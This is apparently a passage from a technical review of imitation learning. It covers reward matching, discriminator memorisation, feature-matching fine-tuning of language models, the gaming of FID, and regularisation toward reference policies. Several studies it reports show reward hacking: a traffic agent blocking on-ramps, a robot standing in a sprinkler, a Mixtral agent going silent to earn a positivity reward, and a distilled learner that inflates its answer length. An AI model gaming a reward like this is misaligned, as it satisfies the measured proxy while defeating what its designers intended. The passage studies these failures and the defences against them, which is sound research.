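Huey and colleagues trained policies on ten Meta-world tasks with one video each. They kept the first fifth of each video at its original speed and made the rest five to ten times faster. The score was the time the learner spent in the solved state, as a fraction of the expert's time. They repeated the test with unaltered videos. They also trained a simulated humanoid to hold four arm poses while standing, using ten computed images per pose as demonstrations. Its score was the number of steps, out of 120, that it held the pose.

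| Reward | Arm, altered videos | Arm, unaltered videos | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic time warping | 0.01 | 0.21 | 5.1 |
| Optimal transport | 0.04 | 0.47 | 14.7 |
| TemporalOT | 0.11 | 0.43 | 6.55 |
| Subgoal checklist | 0.16 | 0.26 | 10.4 |
| ORCA without pretraining | 0.49 | 0.33 | 62.9 |
| ORCA | 0.50 | 0.57 | 43.3 |

The researchers report that ORCA improves on TemporalOT, which they take to be the best frame-matching method, 4.5-fold for the arm and 6.6-fold for the humanoid. For the humanoid, however, plain optimal transport did better than TemporalOT, so the improvement over the best frame-matching method is about threefold. For the arm, the checklist is also a strong competitor. It is a simple rule under which each subgoal counts as done once the learner gets close enough, and the next one then becomes the target. ORCA's score for the arm is about three times the checklist's.

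These are still large differences, and they support the argument that order matters when the timing is off. But ORCA's scores varied widely around the average of 0.50, from 0.04 or less on three of the ten arm tasks to 1.25 on a task where the arm has to pick up a stick and push a bottle with it. The humanoid also received an extra reward for staying upright, and Huey and colleagues had to train a special network to measure distances between its poses, so good results there required more than handling order correctly.

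With unaltered videos, plain optimal transport, which ignores order, did about as well as TemporalOT. Fu and colleagues had found a clear advantage for TemporalOT on mostly the same tasks, but they used two videos instead of one and counted success at the last step, which may explain some of the disagreement.

ORCA normally pretrains the learner on TemporalOT's reward for the first half of training. Without this, the learner in the stick task moved straight to the bottle. The arm starts close to the stick, so it got partial credit for the early subgoals without picking the stick up. Pretraining raised the average from 0.33 to 0.57 with unaltered videos, but made no difference with altered ones and hurt the humanoid. It seems to help when TemporalOT can already make some progress, and otherwise it takes training time away from ORCA's reward.

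### The costs of matching more

Matching longer sequences can tie the learner to timing details that don't matter or that it can't reproduce. Burnwal and colleagues point out that matching pairs assumes the learner can make the expert's transitions. If an expert moves two cells per step and the learner only one, they share no pairs of different cells, even though the learner passes through every cell the expert visits. ORCA tolerates differences in speed but not unreachable subgoals. A single frame that the learner can never match better than 0.01 caps the reward for the whole task at 0.01, and Huey and colleagues acknowledge that the policy will then fail.

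ORCA's tolerance also has a drawback, because its reward favours speed. The learner receives up to 1 for every step it spends at the final subgoal, so it gains by getting there as early as possible. Speed is therefore one of the variables that ORCA maximises rather than matches. Its score of 1.25 in the stick task means the learner spent 25% more time in the solved state than the expert. Speed is good for pushing a bottle, but a robot hurrying with a full cup might spill it, and the learner would leave out an expert's pause to let someone pass. Coverage also never falls, so a detour between two subgoals only delays later rewards, even if the robot breaks a vase on the way.

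*FOCUS* (Cândido Ramos, Blondé and colleagues, 2026) takes an intermediate approach. It compares a short stretch of the learner's movement with several randomly chosen stretches of the demonstration and gives most weight to the ones that fit best. Within each stretch, it uses optimal transport on pairs of successive states, which preserves the direction of movement without requiring the learner to be at a particular point in the recording. The method worked well for simulated walking and running, including with a humanoid that has 152 muscles, but these movements repeat themselves. In a task with distinct stages, the comparison would not make the learner go through them in order.

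Liu and colleagues instead train a network to predict how far apart in time two frames of a demonstration are. The learner's reward at each step is the progress the network predicts. With an added signal for success, the method solved nine of ten Meta-world tasks almost perfectly, but needed 100 videos per task. It also has trouble with repeated images. If a hand reaches for a drawer and later withdraws through the same position, the same image may appear four steps from the end and again one step from the end. A network that receives only single frames will estimate the average, 2.5, both times. Liu and colleagues suggest giving it the preceding frames as well.

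### When order can stay unmatched

Order needs no separate treatment when the matched variables record it. A robot can't put a cup on the table before picking it up, so matching the cup's position along with the robot's pose rules out doing those steps in the wrong order. In the machine example, the designer could add a variable for whether the machine is running. "Hand inside, machine running" is then a single state that the expert never visits, and an ordinary discriminator can penalise it. If no physical variable records the relevant history, the designer can add an artificial one, such as whether the robot has already been to the switch. This is often simpler than matching sequences. The policy also needs the same information, which is why Huey and colleagues gave their arm policies the elapsed time.

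It is also safe to ignore order when nobody cares about it, as with which plate a robot puts on the table first or which foot it starts walking with. If people do care, the true reward depends on the history of the run. That reward lies outside the span of any features of single frames, so the guarantees from matching those features don't apply.

How much order matters also depends on how the learner trains. *Minimal Ingredients for Reward Assignment from Expert Demonstrations* (Dong, Omori and Ross, 2025) compared four reward rules on 32 benchmarks. Two ignore order: optimal transport, and the distance to the nearest state anywhere in the demonstration. The other two, TemporalOT and a rule that compares each state only with the corresponding segment of the demonstration, take order into account. Order often made little difference for learners that train on a fixed collection of recorded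 runs. On one set of recordings of a hopping robot, the nearest-state rule scored 87.0 and the segment rule 87.7. Order mattered more with several demonstrations, and learners that had to practise for themselves made little or no progress without it.

A plausible explanation is that recorded runs already contain purposeful movement, and the reward only has to pick out the better ones. A learner that practises for itself, however, can find shortcuts that nobody recorded. Under the nearest-state rule, for instance, it can get a perfect score by standing still at the start of the demonstration.

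Before training, a designer can check for this kind of problem by rearranging a demonstration into a harmful order and scoring the result. If the score is the same as the original's, matching does not rule out that order.

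## Matching on pixels, text and learned features

A 64-by-64-pixel camera image with three colour values per pixel contains 12,288 numbers, none of which is the position of the vase. The designers of the humanoids listed the variables to match, but a designer who trains a robot from such images can't, and neither can someone who trains a language model to write like an expert. They either match the raw data or pass it through a neural network and match the network's internal values, called features.

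Matching on pixels, text or learned features can fail in two opposite ways. The matching space may include something the learner can't reproduce, such as the lighting in the expert's kitchen, and this one mismatch can outweigh all the others. Or the features may leave out something important without anyone noticing, since nobody knows exactly what they represent.

### One variable the learner can't match

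By the chain rule, adding a variable to the matching space cannot lower the divergence. The damage from a mismatched variable depends on how much the learner and the expert overlap. Suppose a lamp is on in 90% of the expert's frames and 10% of the learner's, regardless of what the robot is doing. With the reward log c − log(1 − c), where c is the discriminator's output, the best discriminator adds about 2.2 to the reward for every bright frame and subtracts 2.2 for every dark one. This makes the reward noisy, but the robot still gets more reward when it moves like the expert.

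If the lamp is always on for the expert and always off for the learner, the discriminator can tell their frames apart by brightness alone, and its best output c for a learner frame is 0. Under another common reward, −log(1 − c), the reward is then 0 for every learner frame, whether the robot delivers the cup or drops it. The Jensen-Shannon divergence stays at its maximum, ln 2 or about 0.69, and the robot's movements cannot reduce it.

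With few demonstrations, a discriminator can use a variable to tell the expert from the learner even if the variable has the same distribution for both. In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) trained simulated arms from camera images, using 100 demonstrations per task from people steering the arm by hand. In one task, the arm had to lift a red block, and the researchers added a blue and a green block that were irrelevant to the task. These blocks started in random places for both the expert and the learner, but 100 demonstrations contain only 100 starting arrangements. The discriminator memorised them and identified the demonstrations with perfect accuracy.

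Two more tests support this explanation. In the first, the researchers recorded 25 extra demonstrations and kept them out of training. The discriminator's output approached 1 for the demonstrations it had trained on but fell below 0.5 for the new ones, so it classified unfamiliar expert recordings as the learner's. In the second, the learner's practice runs started from the block arrangements in the demonstrations, which made memorising those arrangements useless, and the learner did much better.

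The problem can get worse as the learner improves. When the learner gets better at lifting the red block, the block's movement becomes less useful for telling the learner from the expert, so the discriminator relies more on irrelevant details. Żołna and colleagues therefore also ended practice runs early, once the discriminator's score had stayed high for ten steps. This kept successful behaviour rare in the learner's data, so the discriminator could still treat it as a sign of the expert.

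Another experiment simulated the extreme case by giving every expert frame a fixed reward of 1 and every learner frame a reward of 0. The learner could still learn a little from this, because its training data included the demonstrations. It got about half the usual reward on the simple lifting task and made no progress with the extra blocks.

### Making the discriminator unlearn

Żołna and colleagues' method, TRAIL, uses two sets of frames that differ only in irrelevant ways. The simplest choice is the first ten frames of each demonstration and of each practice run. Neither the expert nor the learner has done much by then, so any difference between the two sets has little to do with skill. Whenever the discriminator classifies at least half of these frames correctly, training reverses its usual objective on them, which pushes the discriminator to stop using the features that separate the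 two sets.

The table gives the best reward, out of 200, in the first 12 hours of training. The arm earns one point for each step at which it has the block lifted. "Distortion" means random changes to the brightness, contrast, cropping and rotation of the images. Both methods ended practice runs early.

| Task | Discriminator | With distortion | Without distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | Ordinary | about 165 | about 115 |
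| Lift | TRAIL | about 155 | about 165 |
| Lift, extra blocks | Ordinary | about 30 | about 5 |
| Lift, extra blocks | TRAIL | about 180 | about 10 |

The extra blocks made the ordinary method fail, and TRAIL was unharmed only when the researchers also distorted the images. The first ten frames probably don't contain everything that a discriminator might memorise about the later ones. TRAIL also worked when the expert's gripper was light and the learner's was dark, a difference that made the ordinary method perform worse.

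TRAIL requires designers to find data in which only irrelevant variables differ, though they don't have to list those variables. Recordings of random movements in both settings worked about as well as early frames. Żołna and colleagues warn that for some tasks, where the differences change over time, such data may be impossible to find.

The blue and green blocks play the same role as the vase in the earlier examples. In principle, a TRAIL discriminator can still penalise a robot that knocks one over, because no fallen block appears in the early frames. But a network that has learned to ignore a block's starting position may also ignore its final position. The researchers measured only success at the task, so we don't know what happened to the blue and green blocks.

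### Later remedies

Jaegle, Sulsky and colleagues (2021), in *Imitation by Predicting Observations*, did without a discriminator. They trained one model to predict the expert's next observation from the last one, and another to do the same for the learner. The reward at each step is

log p_expert(next | last) − log p_learner(next | last)

A background that stays the same throughout a run is easy to predict from the previous frame, so it should contribute similar amounts to both terms and largely cancel out. The method performed about as well as GAIL on standard control tasks and better on versions with added irrelevant variables. However, these tests used low-dimensional measurements instead of images.

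*Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance*, by Ovinnikov and Buhmann (2023), applies an idea from image classification. A classifier may learn to tell cows from camels by the background, which works for some collections of photographs and fails for others. The remedy is to penalise it for relying on cues whose reliability changes between collections. In the paper, the penalty is the squared slope of the discriminator's loss with respect to a multiplier on its output. If the slope is zero, making the discriminator more or less confident would not improve its predictions.

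With a training algorithm that reuses old practice runs, the penalty raised GAIL's score on a simulated four-legged robot from 2,163 to 4,291, close to the expert's 4,304. It also helped on three other robots, though one still scored only about a quarter as high as its expert. On a simple navigation task, Ovinnikov and Buhmann's results show the penalised version beating the unpenalised one in only 16 of 32 comparisons, which is what chance would produce, although they report a consistent benefit. They left images to future work, so how the method handles lighting or backgrounds is unknown.

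For video, Giammarino, Queeney and Paschalidis (2024), in *Visually Robust Adversarial Imitation Learning from Videos with Contrastive Learning*, train the feature network to remove the mismatch before the features reach the discriminator. They make two randomly altered copies of each short clip, for instance one brighter and one darker. The network learns to give these copies similar features and to give different clips different features. It also learns to predict future reward, so that the features keep the information needed for the task.

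When the expert's videos and the learner's differed in lighting, this method scored 895, while an earlier method with the same brightness changes but without the contrastive training scored 65. With a larger visual mismatch, this method scored 509 and the earlier one 206, and both scores varied a lot between training runs. All these tests were in simulation.

The method struggled even with the easier mismatch when it used no alterations, or a broad mix of brightness, colour and geometric changes. To choose suitable alterations, the designer therefore has to know in advance roughly how the two settings differ. The alterations also determine what the learner no longer has to match. For the larger mismatch, Giammarino and colleagues changed the colours at random, so the learned features should contain little information about colour, including the colour of a warning light.

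### Matching the features of a language model

In text, the features usually come from another language model. Standard fine-tuning on expert text raises the probability of each next token given the expert's preceding tokens. Like behavioural cloning, this gives the model no practice at continuing from its own mistakes. In *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026) have the learner write whole stretches of text itself and match their features to those of expert text. They call this energy-based fine-tuning.

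Let c be a context, such as a programming question, and y a completion. The feature map φ turns the two together into a long list of numbers. The loss is

average over c of ‖ E_learner[φ(c, y)] − E_data[φ(c, y)] ‖²

This is the squared distance between the learner's average features and the average features of real text in the same context. One round works like this:

1. Before training, copy the learner and freeze the copy, which serves as the feature network.
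2. Give the learner a context from the data and let it write several completions, each only eight tokens long.
3. Run the context and each completion through the frozen copy. At the last token, record the internal values a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the network. Scale each of the three lists to length one and join them. Do the same for the real completion.
4. Reward each completion for having features like those of the real one, and penalise it for having features like those of the learner's other completions. Without the penalty, the learner would do best by writing the same thing every time.
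5. Update the learner to make the better-rewarded completions more likely.

The researchers also rescale the features ("whitening"), so that the few directions in which they vary most don't dominate the loss.

### What the features leave open

If every possible completion had its own yes-or-no feature, the average features would determine the whole distribution, as they do for states. More generally, minimising the loss leads to the true distribution if different distributions over completions always have different average features.

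The trouble is the number of possible completions. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^40 completions of eight tokens, and a few thousand features can fix at most a few thousand facts about how the probability is spread over them. As a tiny example, take four completions with two features each:

| Completion | Features | Real text | Learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 50% | 0 |
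| B | (−1, 0) | 50% | 0 |
| C | (0, 1) | 0 | 50% |
| D | (0, −1) | 0 | 50% |

The average is (0, 0) in both cases, so the loss is zero even though the learner never writes anything that occurs in the real text. Matching the average constrains the learner more when the real text always continues in the same way. If the real completion is always A, the average is (1, 0). Every completion's features have length one, so the learner can reach that average only by always writing A.

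Jelassi and colleagues don't prove that their feature map is rich enough. They hypothesise that it comes close because it has so many dimensions.

Jelassi and colleagues also add the ordinary next-token loss, multiplied by a small weight. They say the two losses have the same minimum, and the extra term just helps the model get better at predicting real text sooner. In their tests, the weight had almost no effect on the feature loss or on the accuracy of the model's code. A finite feature map would be another good reason to add the term. In the example, the features miss the fault in a learner that writes only C and D, but the next-token loss is infinite for that learner and so rules it out.

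The main results come from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 100,000 programming questions with solutions. Cross-entropy measures how badly a model predicts real text token by token, so lower is better.

| Training | Solved with one answer | Solved within 16 tries | Cross-entropy | Feature loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.4% | 71.5% | 0.338 | 0.361 |
| Next-token loss | 48.3% | 72.8% | 0.289 | 0.315 |
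| Reward for passing tests | 53.5% | 75.2% | 0.774 | 0.442 |
| Feature matching | 54.8% | 77.1% | 0.207 | 0.258 |

As expected, feature matching has the lowest feature loss. It also reduced cross-entropy to about 0.25 without any next-token loss, below the 0.289 from training on cross-entropy directly. Cross-entropy improved even though it wasn't matched, so the features must carry a lot of information about the text. By contrast, the model trained to pass tests wrote better code but became much worse at predicting real text than it was before training.

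Feature matching and the reward for passing tests are about equally accurate. When training begins with a round of ordinary fine-tuning, 52.9% of sampled answers are correct with the test reward and 50.8% with feature matching, while the shares of problems solved within four tries are 66.2% and 65.8%. In translation, feature matching scored 0.725 on a standard quality measure, slightly above the 0.717 for ordinary fine-tuning. Its clearest advantage is on raw code without tests, where the test reward can't be used. There it solved 54.8% of problems with one answer, compared with 50.4% for ordinary fine-tuning.

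A designer can't tell from these results which properties of the text the features represent. Jelassi and colleagues describe their objective as targeting meaning, but when they replaced the trained feature network with one with random weights, results got only modestly worse. Features from a larger trained network were no better than those from the small one. Żołna and colleagues also found that a discriminator using features from a random network did reasonably well with the extra blocks. Good results are therefore weak evidence that the features capture any particular property. Someone who needs the learner's code to be as secure as the expert's would have to test its security separately.

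### Text discriminators

A discriminator can learn its own features while it trains. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, used one to imitate GPT-5-Chat, a closed model that returns only text. The learners were open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The discriminator starts as a copy of the learner with an added output that gives each answer a score D. Its loss for a pair of answers to the same question is

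−log σ( D(teacher's answer) − D(learner's answer) )

where σ converts the difference into a probability. A lead of two points for the teacher's answer corresponds to 88% confidence that it is the teacher's. The learner's reward is the score of its own answer.

When another model, GPT-4o, judged answers to everyday chat questions, the largest learner scored 52.1, the teacher 51.7, and a copy given ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's answers 50.6. Human judges also preferred the new method. In almost all comparisons, it won more than half the time and lost less than 30% of the time.

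Saturation was a risk here too. The researchers first trained the learner on the teacher's answers for one pass through the data, and trained the discriminator alongside it. When the learner skipped this step, the 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 50.8 to 49.7, which they attribute to the discriminator telling the learner's answers from the teacher's too easily. Using a discriminator larger than the learner didn't help.

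Freezing the discriminator had the same effect as in the experiment on response length described earlier. After about 300 steps the learner's answers began to run to as many as 1,300 tokens. With continual updates, Ye and colleagues saw no sign of reward hacking over thousands of steps. The average lengths of the largest learner's answers, in tokens, suggest a smaller version of the same problem:

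| Test questions | Teacher | Learner before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | With discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat | 329 | 322 | 319 | 439 |
| Dolly | 149 | 202 | 151 | 263 |
| SelfInst | 189 | 252 | 200 | 284 |
| Vicuna | 379 | 475 | 403 | 500 |

The learner's answers became longer on all four sets of questions, moving away from the teacher's length each time, although Ye and colleagues write that their method keeps the original model's lengths. On LMSYS-Chat, the learner started at almost the teacher's length and ended up a third too long. Length is part of the matching space because the discriminator receives the whole answer, but the learner still didn't match it. The judge may have favoured longer answers, which would inflate the scores.

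The reward also depends on which of the learner's answers the discriminator trains on. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) shows this mathematically. Its method keeps earlier comparisons in the discriminator's training to stabilize the reward, while the learner still trains on fresh answers. The matching space is therefore not fixed in advance, so a designer can't inspect it once and rely on the result.

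### A better score from the same images

Image generation provides the clearest test of how much a learned feature space can miss. The usual way to compare generated images with real ones is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. Inception is a network trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of a collection called ImageNet, and FID uses 2,048 features from just before its final layer. For a single feature, the distance would be

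(difference in means)² + (difference in standard deviations)²

The full version also compares how the features vary together. A lower FID is better.

In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (2022), Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues suspected that FID mostly reflects ImageNet categories, which don't include people or faces. In generated portraits, the areas that affected FID most were often outside the face, in places where the network detected things like bow ties and seat belts.

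The researchers then lowered FID without altering any images. First they selected generated images so that each category, such as "seat belt", was Inception's top prediction as often as it was for the real images. This reduced FID by around 10%. Next they generated 250,000 images, calculated the weights that would minimize FID, and drew 50,000 images according to those weights. As a check, they evaluated the same selections using features from CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions.

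| Images | FID before | FID after | Change | Change with CLIP features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 5.30 | 1.78 | −66% | −4% |
| Cats | 8.25 | 3.05 | −63% | −11% |
| Cars | 5.65 | 2.11 | −63% | −5% |
| Places | 12.96 | 3.59 | −72% | −11% |
| Dogs | 10.25 | 5.92 | −42% | −5% |

The selected images looked no better, even though FID improved by 60%, which would normally count as a breakthrough. The images with the highest weights contained visible flaws about as often as those with the lowest. For faces, FID fell almost as much when images were matched only on which few categories Inception ranked highest, so category statistics explain most of the effect. Matching how often seat belts appear in the real images does make the generated set more similar, but people don't use FID to measure that kind of similarity.

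The same thing can happen by accident. One image generator trained with the help of an ImageNet classifier had about the same FID as StyleGAN2, although its faces were more distorted. Comparing CLIP features instead correctly ranked StyleGAN2 higher. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues still consider FID reliable for tracking a single training run, but recommend confirming improvements with features from a network that wasn't trained on ImageNet.

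### What has replaced FID

Researchers first tried better features. *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (2023) ranks image generators by the same distance computed with DINOv2, a network trained without category labels, and lists how often people mistook generated images for real ones or real ones for generated. In one group of generators, the distance falls from 1,301 to 306 as people's error rate rises from 9% to 39%, though the two measures don't rank every generator in the same order. But *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* (2026) reports that FID can get worse as images improve if the real images are very varied, and that this dependence on the choice of real images remains with DINOv2.

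By 2026, FID was no longer informative for the best image generators. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) trained generators directly on Fréchet distances and reached an FID of 0.72. Real photographs from the ImageNet validation set score 1.68 against the training set, so by this measure the generated images were better than real ones, although people can still tell them apart. Generators trained on more modern features produced better-looking images but had a worse FID.

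The researchers propose a measure that combines six feature spaces. In each space, they divide the generated images' distance from the training data by that of real validation images, then average the six ratios. A score of 1 means the generated images are as close to the training data as the validation images are. Their best generator scored 1.89. *FeaTok* (2026) has since adopted this measure, but other papers still report FID and add a second distance as a check. *Velocity Scaling in Flow Matching* (2026), for example, does this with DINOv2. A single average doesn't show where the mismatch lies. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026) divides the total distance exactly among directions in the feature space, so researchers can work out what each part represents.

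Training a model to minimize a distance is more likely to exploit what the distance fails to measure than only reporting the distance is. In *AdvFD*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) computed a single noise pattern to add to every image from a finished generator, solely to lower FID. The noise was plainly visible, yet it lowered FID from 3.31 to 2.56. Ordinary training on Inception features led to the same kind of failure. Over 25,000 steps, the distance in those features fell by 29.4%, while the distance in CLIP features, which training didn't use, rose by 8.5%.

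Their remedy keeps the fixed feature networks and adds one that keeps learning. This network is trained to maximize the distance between real and generated images, while the generator is trained to minimize it. Whitening stops the network from increasing the distance just by scaling up its features. Compared with fixed features alone, this improved the combined measures by 32% to 41%. The added network also reintroduces the discriminator in a different form. Żołna and colleagues point out that a generator can control every pixel of its images. A robot can't change the lighting in the expert's videos, so a network trained to find every remaining difference is riskier for robots.

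The selection experiment is easier to apply here. A designer could collect many practice runs, keep only those in which the vase broke, and weight them to bring their features as close as possible to those of the demonstrations. If the distance gets about as low as it does for runs in which the vase stayed intact, matching the features doesn't protect the vase, even though the camera recorded it every time. A large remaining distance is more encouraging but not conclusive, because training can produce behaviour that isn't in any of the collected runs.

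## Constraining what the match leaves undecided

If the matching space leaves out the vase, or includes it only through features that nobody can interpret, the designer can still protect it, most obviously by penalizing the learner for breaking things. It may also help to keep the learner close to a policy that already behaves acceptably, to have people teach it the missing features, or to infer from the state of a room what its owners have taken care of.

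### Penalties for known problems

A penalty lowers the reward whenever some measured quantity is too high. Shen, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *DAMP*, train a humanoid to cross stairs and cobblestones without cameras. *Echo in the Steps* (2026) covers parkour, and *HLO-AMP* (2026) covers walking while handling objects. All three build on adversarial motion priors and use a list of penalties with these weights:

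| Penalised quantity | *Echo in the Steps* | Shen and colleagues | *HLO-AMP* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torque | −0.01, only near the motor's limit | none, but −0.001 for energy | −0.0005 |
| Abrupt changes of action | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.25 |
| Joints at or beyond their limits | −1.5 | −5 | −10 |
| Feet slipping on the ground | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| Unwanted contact | −1 | −50 | −10, only above 6,000 newtons |

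The weights in a row aren't directly comparable, because each system measures the quantity differently. A weight's effect depends on its penalty's size relative to the system's other rewards. The robot of Shen and colleagues earns up to 1.2 per step for moving at the requested speed and loses 50 for each body part that collides with something. A step in which one body part collides therefore cancels the full speed reward from about 42 steps, or 0.8 seconds of walking. This is a large penalty, but a learner will still bump into something if it gains more than that by doing so.

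Lists like these are partly a record of unmatched variables that caused trouble. Motion recordings contain no torques or motor commands, so a robot can earn a high style reward while it strains its motors or jerks from one command to the next. The 6,000-newton limit in *HLO-AMP* is roughly the weight of 600 kilograms, and it was probably added because a simulated robot had hit something that hard. *SP-HLM* (2026) reuses an earlier system's reward and adds penalties for undesired foot motions, which suggests that those motions had been a problem. This evidence is circumstantial, though, because researchers also copy lists from one project to the next, and a term can remain after the problem it was meant to solve is gone.

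The number of penalties varies a lot. *Scaling Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots* (2026) has only two, −0.1 for changes of action and −10 for joint limits. It makes the robot follow recorded motions frame by frame, which leaves less undecided than matching a distribution and may help explain why it has so few. But *SP-HLM* also follows its reference motions closely and has five penalties, so close tracking can't be the whole explanation.

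Joint limits are an unusual constraint here because joint angles are usually matched already. A discriminator may hardly respond to a joint that exceeds its limit once in a thousand steps, but on a real robot that could be enough to damage a motor. The penalty gives these rare events more weight than the match does.

Penalties can also create new problems. A robot penalized for using energy and for letting its feet slip can reduce both penalties by barely lifting its feet. This may be why Shen and colleagues also reward the time each foot spends in the air, with a weight of 3, and why *SP-HLM* has a similar reward with a weight of 4.

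When Shen and colleagues removed the motion prior and kept the other rewards and penalties, the robot handled difficult terrain less well. On stairs it reached an average difficulty level of 4.7 instead of 5.8. It also tended to move its left and right sides differently, and the remaining rewards and penalties included no term for symmetry. In tests on hardware, the robot lifted its legs too high and knocked its ankles. The researchers didn't test the motion prior without the penalties, so we don't know how much damage the penalties prevent.

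To protect the vase this way, the designer has to think of the vase in advance, put a breakable one in the simulator, and set a penalty for breaking it. If the penalty is too low, the robot breaks vases whenever that saves enough time, and if it is too high, the robot may stay away from the table.

### Staying close to a reference policy

A designer who can't list everything that might go wrong may still have a policy that rarely causes trouble, such as the robot's previous controller. The designer can then penalize the learner more the further it moves from this reference policy. Demonstrations often lack data on objects or forces, but the designer can run the reference policy in the simulator and record everything there.

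The usual penalty is the KL divergence between the learner's action probabilities and those of the reference policy, measured in each state the learner reaches. Developers of language models adopted it early because it is easy to compute. But small changes in actions can add up to a large change in states. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) shows this with a simulated diabetes patient. A learner rewarded mainly for keeping insulin costs low gives slightly less insulin than the reference policy does. Its action probabilities stay close to the reference policy's, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range.

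Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise the difference between the two policies' state distributions, which they estimate with a discriminator. In effect, the learner is matching again, only loosely and on the whole state, with the reference policy as the expert. They also replace KL with the chi-squared divergence,

χ²(p‖q) = Σ_s p(s) · p(s)/q(s) − 1

where p belongs to the learner and q to the reference policy. It grows much faster than KL when the learner does something that the reference policy rarely does. For the learner that breaks the vase in 40% of runs and a reference policy that breaks it in 1%, KL is 1.18, as before, but χ² is 15.4. If the reference policy breaks it once in 10,000 runs, KL rises only to 3.0, but χ² rises to about 1,600.

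Their main theorem concerns an agent that maximises a flawed reward, the proxy. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward over the states and actions of the reference policy. Measure every gain relative to the reference policy, in standard deviations of the reward in question. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × ( proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²) )

provided that the learner never does anything the reference policy never does. With r = 0.8 and χ² = 0.25, the subtracted term is 0.3. A proxy gain of 0.4 thus guarantees a true gain of at least 0.125, while a proxy gain of 0.2 guarantees nothing. The guarantee becomes very weak when the correlation is low. For a given χ², the proxy gain can't exceed √χ², so with r = 0.3 the learner must achieve more than 95% of the largest possible proxy gain before the theorem promises any improvement at all.

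The experiments used tasks in which the proxy was known to lead agents astray. In the traffic task, for example, the proxy was average speed, and an agent without a penalty blocked the motorway's on-ramps so that the cars already on it could move freely. In the pandemic task, the proxy left out the political cost of lockdowns. The tomato task paid a robot extra for standing in a sprinkler, from where all the plants appeared to be watered. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, so higher is better:

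| | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy without a penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| χ² penalty on states | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | 9.07 |
| χ² penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

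The penalty on actions prevented disaster in all four tasks but brought essentially no improvement over the reference policy in the pandemic and glucose tasks. Penalising states and actions together improved on the reference policy in all four. It closed 86% of the gap between the reference policy and an agent trained on the true reward in the glucose task, but only 11% in the pandemic task. Comparing states alone was worse than comparing actions in the traffic task, possibly because the theorem applies to state-only comparisons only when the reward doesn't depend on the action.

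The table shows each penalty at its best, because the researchers chose its strength by looking at the true reward. Liu, Sun and Zheng point out in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) that a designer who doesn't know the true reward can't do this. They also found that learners with the state penalty still did things the reference policy never did, even though the penalty for doing so should in theory be unlimited. The discriminator estimated poorly because the original method updated it only a few times per round. More updates reduced this behavior considerably.

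In the pandemic and glucose tasks, however, Liu and colleagues detected no excursions by any learner, but they couldn't rule out that the discriminator had missed rare events. A broken vase would be such an event. More data helps only slowly, because the data-dependent part of their error bound shrinks with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving it takes 16 times as many samples.

One method trains the learner against the worst reward that still has the assumed correlation with the proxy. A variant also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. The variant gave the best protection against bad rewards built from those features, but its advantage shrank when the evaluation included features missing from training. The general version was barely affected. So a feature list that leaves out what people care about can weaken this protection too.

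None of these experiments combined the penalty with imitation. A designer who adds it to a matching objective would also have to make sure that the discriminator's input includes the state of the vase and that the reference policy avoids damaging it.

### When the reference policy is a learned imitator

The most convenient reference policy in imitation learning is one cloned from the demonstrations. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that staying close to such a clone may not prevent bad behaviour.

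Part of the problem is that KL divergences don't add up like distances. Suppose the expert never breaks the vase, but the clone breaks it in 1% of runs because it didn't learn from the demonstrations to always avoid this. The divergence from expert to clone is only 0.01, so the clone counts as a good imitator. A learner that behaves exactly like the clone has a divergence of zero from it. But the learner's divergence from the expert is infinite, since it does something the expert never does.

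The learner can also amplify the clone's uncertainty. Cohen and colleagues analyse an ideal imitator that assigns some weight to every pattern a computer program could produce, with more weight on shorter programs. In a new situation, it still gives some weight to the expert behaving quite differently. For instance, "act as before until the first power cut, then do whatever earns the most reward" fits all the demonstrations if none of them includes a power cut. Each extra bit of program halves a pattern's weight, so if the new rule took 20 more bits to write down, it would keep about a millionth of the weight. The learner could then switch to it while diverging from the clone by about 14 nats.

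This penalty applies only once, however long the learner follows the new rule. Adding demonstrations barely helps, because they rule out changes of behaviour after events that have already happened, but simple events keep happening for the first time.

One experiment tested part of this argument with Mixtral, an open language model that was then close to the state of the art. An agent played a teacher in a chat, and its reward was how positive the student's replies sounded. The agent could depart from the original model by a total of 10 or 20 nats per chat. With 20 nats, it learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, and the teacher's silence left room for many such replies. The agent used most of its 20 nats on the first few empty messages. After that, the original model predicted more silence, so the agent could stay silent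 with almost no further departure from it.

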